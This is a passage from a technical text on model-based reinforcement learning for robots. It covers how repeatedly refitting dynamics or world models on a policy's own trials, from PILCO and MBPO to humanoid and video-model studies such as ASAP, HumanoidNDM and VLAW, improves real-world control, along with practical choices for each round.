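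The proofs do not apply directly to neural-network models and simulators, so the case for the loop in this setting is based on experiments. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for inexact models requires a no-regret learner and a nearly optimal planner, and nobody can guarantee either for a large network. Their result also averages over many rounds, while some of the robot studies below ran only one or two.

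### A short history, 2011 to 2019

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) changed both the fit and the design. Its model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a range of outcomes that widens away from the recorded data. The design step carries this range through the whole simulated trial instead of treating the average prediction as true. If the cost is the squared distance from a target, and the predicted distance has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cost is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. A state with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=2$ therefore has an expected cost of 4, while one with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$ has an expected cost of 1.01. As a result, a good average prediction in an unfamiliar region counts for less. Deisenroth and Rasmussen wanted to reduce the harm from trusting a wrong model, and their method learned control tasks from scratch in a few trials.

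The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so it becomes slow as data accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) introduced PETS, which instead fits an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents the machine's randomness, and disagreement between the networks shows where data are scarce.

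*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) changed the design step. Its method, MBPO, trains the policy on short *rollouts* (runs simulated in the model), each starting from a state recorded on the real system. Short rollouts leave less time for errors to build up. In the paper's experiments, even single-step rollouts helped a lot. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such training often uses about 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data, once the engineer trusts the model enough.

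### Correcting a simulator from one batch of recordings

A physics simulator already contains most of a robot's mechanics, so engineers can keep it and learn only a correction. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained policies in simulation to copy human motions such as kicks and jumps, ran them on the real robot, and recorded the states and actions. They then trained a network $\pi^\Delta$ that changes each action before it enters the simulator:

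$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Training starts the simulator from a recorded state, applies the recorded action plus the correction, rewards a close match with the next recorded state, and penalizes large corrections. For the car whose steering is four times as strong as in the model, the ideal correction is $3u$, which turns $u$ into $4u$. Gao and colleagues then froze the correction, trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and ran the new policy on the robot without the correction.

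Such a correction can depend only on the network's inputs. A network given only the current state and action could not reproduce the car with delayed steering, whose next position depends on the previous action. *World Translation* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally assume that whatever the sensors miss can be inferred from the recorded history.

Collecting the data was the hard part. In simulation, a correction for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded motions. On the real robot, the fast motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore used 100 recordings and corrected only four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage made the simulator especially inaccurate.

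After this single round, the average body-position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm in a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm in a celebration move that was not in the data. These are only two motions, but the second suggests that the correction captured something about the robot and not just the recorded movements.

Gao and colleagues also let a second simulator stand in for the real robot, which allowed closer comparisons. When they replayed one second of recorded actions, the position errors were:

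| Simulator | Error |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.8 mm |
| With refitted masses and motor gains | 77.6 mm |
| With a network that corrects the predicted state | 68.1 mm |
| With a network that corrects the action | 37.9 mm |

On the hardest motions, the original policy had a tracking error of 148 mm in the second simulator, and the retrained policy had an error of 129 mm. A policy tested in the simulator it was trained in had an error of 116 mm, so the correction removed about three fifths of the 32 mm gap.

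ASAP stops after one pass through the loop, without refitting the correction to recordings of the improved policy. More recordings of the old policy would probably have added little. In simulation, ten times as much data reduced the final policy's error by only 0.65%.

Later work has kept the method but changed what each correction covers. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) groups similar motions and fits a separate correction to each group's recordings, which was more accurate than one general correction. The helicopter group used local models for much the same reason. *QuadVerse* (2026) corrects a simulator for a four-legged robot using about ten minutes of real walking. It calibrates the simulated terrain first, so that the motor correction doesn't absorb errors that come from the ground.

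### A new model every few seconds

*HumanoidNDM* (2026) runs the whole loop on the same type of humanoid. It replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts the next state from the last ten states and actions, so the model can represent short delays. Each round takes about 13 seconds: 10 to run the motion and return to the starting position, and 3 to refit the model and improve the policy. The robot can complete 200 rounds in an hour.

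The tests used policies trained in simulation on an undisturbed robot. The experimenters then added a disturbance and ran the loop, with 50 recorded trajectories for the pen task and 200 for the others. Each result is an average of three runs:

| Task | Measure | Before | After | Policy trained with the weight simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing on one leg, 1.5 kg on each calf | Time the raised foot stays up | 0 s | 1.90 s | 0.40 s |
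| Swinging the arms, 1.5 kg on one hand | Height the loaded hand reaches | 0.98 m | 1.40 m | 1.43 m |
| Capping a pen, 0.75 kg on one hand | Smallest gap between pen and cap | 3.5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The policies also improved under three disturbances that are hard to simulate: elastic bands, a bucket of water and a damaged motor. In the pen task, the robot went from missing the pen to capping it, although the average position error fell by only 2%. A general measure of tracking error can therefore understate improvements that determine whether a task succeeds.

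In these rounds, *HumanoidNDM* adds slow random variation, at most one cycle per second, to the motion that the policy tries to follow, and the policy's own feedback keeps the robot steady. On the real robot, this caused about a thirteenth as much joint jitter as adding random noise to the actions, and only slightly more than adding no variation. In simulation, it produced a better final policy than running the current policy alone. Abbeel and Ng's argument for dropping exploration is therefore weaker when the engineer can vary the task gently and a fall is unlikely.

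Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, refit even more aggressively, because the disturbance on their quadrotor can change during the flight. They keep a simple physics model fixed and train three small networks on the last 2 to 5 seconds of flight to predict the acceleration the model leaves out. They update the networks every 3 seconds and the policy every 5.

In simulation with a strong constant disturbance, the hovering error was 1.23 m without adaptation and 0.105 m with it. A competing controller, trained in advance on randomly varied disturbances, had an error of 0.231 m under this disturbance, which was outside its training range. Under weaker disturbances, it did about as well as the adapted policy. On a real quadrotor with an extra 70 g attached and a fan blowing at it, the policy adapted within two or three updates.

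Such a short memory works here because the physics model retains information missing from the recent data. It is also risky because a few seconds of steady hovering provide little excitation. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned dynamics affect the policy, which determines the next data, and they suggest adding active exploration.

### Video models refitted on a policy's own trials

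The state is hard to write down for tasks such as folding or scooping, so some robot learners use a *world model* that predicts the next camera images from the current images and the robot's actions. The policy is often a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into actions.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, ran two rounds of the loop with a robot arm and five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They started with 25 expert demonstrations of each. A round then had four steps:

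1. The robot attempts each kind of task 50 times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure.
2. The engineers refit a pretrained world model to all the trials so far, together with DROID, a large set of earlier robot recordings.
3. The policy makes 500 simulated attempts at each task in the world model, and a vision-language model judges which ones succeed.
4. The engineers train the policy to copy the successful real and simulated attempts.

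Adding the policy's own trials, including its failures, to the training data made the world model better at predicting failure. On 50 recorded clips in which the robot touched an object, a model refitted only to demonstrations wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 real failures. With the trials added, the model did so for one. It also became slightly worse at recognizing real successes, missing four of 30 instead of two. The second model had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including failures, but one would expect a model that has hardly seen a failure to predict success too often.

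The final policy's success rate was 39.2 percentage points higher than the starting policy's. With the same number of real attempts, a policy trained only to copy the successful ones improved by 27.6 points, and the world model added the other 11.6.

Unlike a model of positions and speeds, a video model may show a successful grasp that doesn't match the actions it was given, and a policy that copies those actions learns the wrong behavior. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) adapts VLAW and screens simulated attempts for this mismatch, which the success judge alone would miss, as well as for progress on the task.

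### How much fresh data add

None of these robot studies compares repeated collection with a single batch of equal size while keeping everything else fixed. *HumanoidNDM* comes fairly close in simulation, where it gave its own method and ASAP 200 trajectories each, across five motions and three disturbances. Its method reduced the position error by 30%, and ASAP by 23%. But the two methods use different models and train the policy differently, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence about the value of repeated rounds.

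*I3L* (2026) has a fair design for such a comparison, though it refits policies instead of dynamics models. It trains robots on 100 episodes with human corrections. One version collects all 100 while the original policy is running, and the other collects them in four rounds of 25, updating the policy after each round. In principle, repeated rounds are better because later corrections can address mistakes that the improved policy still makes, while some corrections in a single batch address mistakes that a first update would have removed. Applying the same design to a dynamics model would show how much the timing of the data matters.

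*Rollback* (2026) isolates the effect of updating a learned simulator with new real transitions and reports that these updates matter for steady improvement. Together with Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter experiments, which gave every method the same amount of data, this result makes a reasonable case that the benefit of fresh policy data doesn't come only from having more data.

**A large offline dataset can make the first rounds unnecessary.** Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a policy inside a world model that had learned from recordings of many different robots. They then tested it on a real arm:

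| Task | Starting policy | After training in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 78% |

The policy made these gains without new trials, and the four tasks were not in the set used to train it in the world model. Sharma and colleagues then refitted the world model to about 100 real trajectories per task and trained the policy again. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose to 95%.

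The drawer task could also be fixed without new trials. Further training in the original world model, starting from a single camera image of the test scene, raised the success rate to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks. The original model was evidently good enough for this task once the policy was trained in the right scene. A low success rate can therefore mean that the policy needs more training in the existing model, which is worth checking before collecting more data.

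The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives another example, DiWA, where a frozen world model learned from a large set of unstructured robot play was enough to adapt policies offline. This works when the old recordings cover the scenes and contacts that the new policy will encounter. World-Gymnast's model fails on starting images far from its training data. A new weight on a robot's arm is also hard to cover in advance, because the same action then has a different effect.

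Demonstrations can reduce the need for fresh data in the same way, as Schaal's pole-balancing robot showed, but they are a poor substitute for data from failures. VLAW's demonstrations were enough to initialize the policy but not to make the world model reliable.

### Choices in each round

**Warm-starting or retraining.** A neural network's fit depends on the parameters training starts from, unlike a linear regression's. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that a world model can overfit its early data and then learn poorly from new data. Resetting the model's parameters during training improved performance, while resetting the policy's parameters made it worse.

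Retraining a small model from scratch every few rounds is therefore a sensible precaution. This would take too much computation for a large pretrained model, but the engineer can restart from the pretrained weights and refit on all the trials. *I3L* does something similar with one of its policies, keeping the large network fixed and training a new small correction from scratch after each round.

If an engineer pools 250 new trials with 50,000 old recordings, the new trials make up about 0.5% of the data and may hardly affect the fit. VLAW instead gives the two sources separate terms in the loss, with an adjustable weight on the old recordings. This resembles Ross and Bagnell's even mix, since every refit includes the old recordings as a fixed source.

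*HumanoidNDM* keeps the last 100 trials. *Live in the Moment* (2022) keeps data from all past policies but samples them unevenly, with a set share for the current policy, to reduce model errors in the states that the next rollouts will visit. As with simpler models, keeping only recent data makes most sense when the machine changes over time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the variance between the predictions of an ensemble of networks to keep the policy from relying on uncertain ones. This lets the policy train on offline data, where no later round of data collection can correct a bad prediction. In a refitting loop, the same variance can be used to stop a rollout early or choose where to collect data.

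The amount of disagreement is harder to interpret. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests this uncertainty estimate, and its title suggests that networks can disagree most where their errors are largest, yet the amount of disagreement may not match the size of those errors. The engineer can check this by comparing the spread of predictions with the actual errors on trials kept out of the fit. If the errors are typically three times the spread, a prediction with a spread of 2 cm needs a margin of about 6 cm.

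The five predictors in *HumanoidNDM* share all but their last layer, which saves computing time. They probably have more errors in common than the three separate networks of Pan and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is accurate.

**Rollout length.** MBPO's short rollouts limit the build-up of model error, but they can also favour actions that bring immediate reward and cause trouble later. *HumanoidNDM* fits its model on 8-step predictions (0.16 seconds) and trains the policy on 128-step rollouts (2.56 seconds), which start from recorded states, as in MBPO. The long rollouts are probably safe because the policy keeps steering back to a fixed motion, which limits how far errors grow.

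The most accurate model doesn't always give the best policy. When Gao and colleagues varied the length of the runs used to train ASAP's correction, 1.5 seconds gave the most accurate replay of recorded actions, but 1.0 second gave the best policy. Testing the resulting policies is therefore a better way to choose the length than using prediction error alone.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that current loops retrain the world model by a fixed procedure, some after every round and some only once. According to the survey, a better rule would keep the new model only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks, but this is still an open problem.

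The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 60% of trials and the new one in 70%. With 50 trials of each, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so 50 trials often aren't enough to tell which policy is better. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 180 trials of each policy, more than VLAW collected for any one kind of task across both rounds. Until the evidence is clear, the engineer should keep the old model and policy in order to be able to undo a bad refit.
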